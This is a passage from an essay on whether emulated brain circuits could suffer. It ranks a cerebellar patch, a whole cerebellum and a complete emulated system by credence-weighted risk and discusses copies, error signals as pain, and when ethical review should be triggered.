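| Any feedback | 5% | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Strong two-way effects between distant parts | 25% | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| Broadcasting to memory and action | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 80% |
| Weighing competing needs | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 1.3% | 6.2% | 78% |

For the whole cerebellum, the average is

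0.05 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.062

Two more guesses turn this into a risk of creating something that can suffer. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that software can have experience. Suppose also that, if each system has experience, the chance that some of it feels good or bad is 2 per cent for the patch, 5 per cent for the cerebellum and 90 per cent for the complete system. The risk for the cerebellum is then

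0.30 × 0.062 × 0.05 = 0.00093

or about 9 in 10,000. For the patch it is about 8 in 100,000, and for the complete system 21 in 100.

The guess about the chance that software can be conscious doesn't affect the order, because lowering it from 30 to 3 per cent divides every risk by ten. This assumes the guess is independent of the four views, which is a simplification, because people who think broadcasting is enough for consciousness are also more likely to think software can be conscious.

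The complete system is about 226 times as risky as the cerebellum alone, because it is 12.5 times as likely to have experience and, if it does, 18 times as likely to feel good or bad. The guess about feeling therefore accounts for more of the difference in risk than all the theories of consciousness in the table combined.

The view that any feedback is enough for experience has only 5 per cent of the weight, but it accounts for three quarters of the patch's chance of experience and nearly half of the whole cerebellum's. If we raise its weight to 25 per cent and lower the broadcasting view's to 20, the cerebellum's chance of experience rises from 6.2 to 18 per cent, while the complete system's rises only from 78 to 81. So people who disagree about the cerebellum may still agree almost exactly about the complete system.

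### Whether an error signal could hurt

The low figure of 5 per cent for feeling depends on the assumption that a climbing fibre's error signal is not a kind of pain. If it were, and the figure increased to 90 per cent, the risk for the whole cerebellum would rise from about 9 in 10,000 to about 170 in 10,000.

Prediction errors and unpleasant experiences can occur without each other. An injection hurts even if the patient knows exactly when it is coming, and an unexpectedly large reward is pleasant even though it differs from what was predicted. A signal that only measures how far a movement missed its target is therefore not enough to establish whether missing was bad for anyone.

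Eyeblink conditioning looks like a harder case because the climbing fibres signal a puff of air that most animals would rather avoid. But the cerebellar nuclei can inhibit the olive, so the signal should weaken as the animal learns to blink in time, even if the puff stays as strong. The signal therefore seems to track what is left to learn. The increase in pain after cerebellar strokes supports the same conclusion.

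Pain also affects much more of an animal's behaviour than a climbing fibre signal does. Someone who burns a hand on a stove stops what she is doing, attends to the injury and treats the stove differently afterwards. A climbing fibre signal changes the synapses of particular Purkinje cells. An emulated patch of cerebellum could receive thousands of these error signals without anything in it weighing one goal against another.

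These arguments make cerebellar pain unlikely but do not rule it out. Birch says that registering prediction errors turned out not to be essential for sustaining a conscious state, but that leaves open what errors would feel like in a system that was conscious for some other reason. If an emulated cerebellum did have experiences, its error signals would be an obvious place to look for unpleasant ones. Researchers who only want to study how activity spreads can leave these signals out, as Yamaura and colleagues did on the K computer, but studying learning requires them.

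### Many copies

Software is easy to copy. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that people could run an emulation several times, stop it, delete it and restore it from a backup. A tiny risk per copy could therefore add up to a large one.

Suppose a laboratory runs each of the 82,944 tiles in the K computer's model as a separate patch. With the invented figures above, the expected number of patches that can suffer is 6.6. This is about 31 times the figure for one complete emulation with a forebrain and body, and about 7,000 times that for the same tissue emulated as a single cerebellum. If we count this way, researchers could make an emulation far worse by cutting it into pieces.

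The expected number is misleading on its own because the risks are not independent. The patches are nearly identical, so if one can suffer, probably all of them can. The laboratory would face roughly a 99.99 per cent chance that nothing suffers and a very small chance that 83,000 systems do. Philosophers also disagree about whether running the same program twice on the same recording would produce two experiences or one.

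Fischer and colleagues make a similar calculation for groups of neurons within a brain. They assign a 5 per cent credence to each of the two premises in the argument for hidden subjects, and another 5 per cent to the idea that the whole brain divides into conscious groups of 10,000 neurons. Multiplying these by 8.6 million groups gives an expected total of about 1,076 subjects in one human brain. But they don't recommend acting on such a figure, because a new argument could easily change the credences, and someone could invent an opposite theory on which smaller brains matter most. They suggest limiting how much anyone risks on such numbers while looking for better evidence.

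That is a good reason not to spend heavily on protecting cerebellar patches, but a weaker reason to run millions of them carelessly, since avoiding pointless copies takes little effort. Researchers can save and share the results of a run. A review board could also approve a maximum number of runs along with the type of circuit, and require a new application to exceed it.

### Whether one cerebellum can support a ranking

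A more basic objection is that one example cannot validate a checklist. The cerebellum lacks several suspected ingredients of consciousness at once, so we can't tell from it whether a circuit with two of the five features is safer than one with three. The lack of any report of experience from the cerebellum also doesn't prove that it has none.

A current plan shows where this kind of reasoning can go wrong. According to Scientific American, at least one biotech start-up reportedly hopes to grow human clones without a conscious brain, as replacement bodies. The clones would have no cerebral cortex, and the idea seems to be that nobody would be harmed. But in 2004 the neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with children who had hydranencephaly, a condition in which the cortex is missing. They giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to what happened around them, and Merker could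 not believe that they felt nothing.

The philosopher Matthias Michel suggests that the children's reactions might be unconscious, since people with blindsight also respond to things they insist they cannot see. Even if he is right, someone who used only the first three questions could pass a midbrain circuit as safe when, according to a serious theory, it is the source of feeling. The question about better and worse states is meant to prevent this, and nobody could have learned from the cerebellum alone that it was needed.

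Defenders of the proposal can reply that they only need to know which circuits are riskier, not how risky each one is. This reply works well for the three cases. The complete system contains a whole cerebellum as well as a forebrain and body, so it has everything that might make the cerebellum conscious. If the program's organisation matters to consciousness, then on nearly any theory, adding a forebrain and body should not make experience less likely. The ranking of the three cases therefore doesn't depend on the numbers in the table.

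The proposal works much less well for circuits that don't contain one another. A patch of visual cortex has plenty of excitatory feedback but no needs of its own, while a midbrain circuit may have needs but little excitatory feedback. The visual patch is riskier under recurrent processing theory and the midbrain circuit is riskier under Solms's theory, so counting features can't settle which to emulate first. A ranking also can't establish whether the safest option is safe enough, or how many copies to allow. The proposal is most useful for deciding how to begin, and becomes less useful as researchers move away from the cerebellum.

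### When to think again

Browning and Veit (2023) argue that organoids should get more protection the more conscious they are likely to be. If the same rule applied to emulations, researchers might only need to record the runs of a cerebellar patch and limit their number. For a whole cerebellum, they might also need to run tests that address the five questions before and during use. For a system with a forebrain and body, they could seek the kind of ethical review that Birch proposes for organoids that are sentience candidates, which weighs harms against benefits as in animal research.

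It would be better to agree in advance on what moves a project from one level to the next. Linkenhoker (2026), in *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids*, describes a growing recognition that existing oversight of that field cannot keep up with the technology, and emulation could easily change as fast. Some changes to a system should prompt a review automatically:

- connecting it to a body, or to systems for memory and planning
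- adding anything that regulates arousal or balances competing needs
- moving it to hardware that gives its connections physical form
- running many more copies than the original approval covered.

Researchers should also repeat the five questions when an emulation becomes more accurate, because the answers might change. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call for legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests for how faithfully a model copies a brain. Researchers could ask the five questions alongside those tests, and should repeat the questions after the system has learned something. Birch recommends treating an AI system as a sentience candidate if it shows signs of having learned to recreate features such as a workspace, even if nobody put them there.

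New findings about living brains would also change the order. If distant patches of a real cerebellum affected one another in many different ways, or if a patient who lost her cerebellum also lost a whole kind of experience, even in her dreams, circuits like the cerebellum would no longer be an obvious choice to emulate first. Researchers can now stimulate deep brain structures with focused ultrasound, and Michel says he would be "blown away" if this restored the feeling of pain to someone who had lost it through damage to the cortex. That result would move midbrain circuits towards the end of the order without changing the cerebellum's place.
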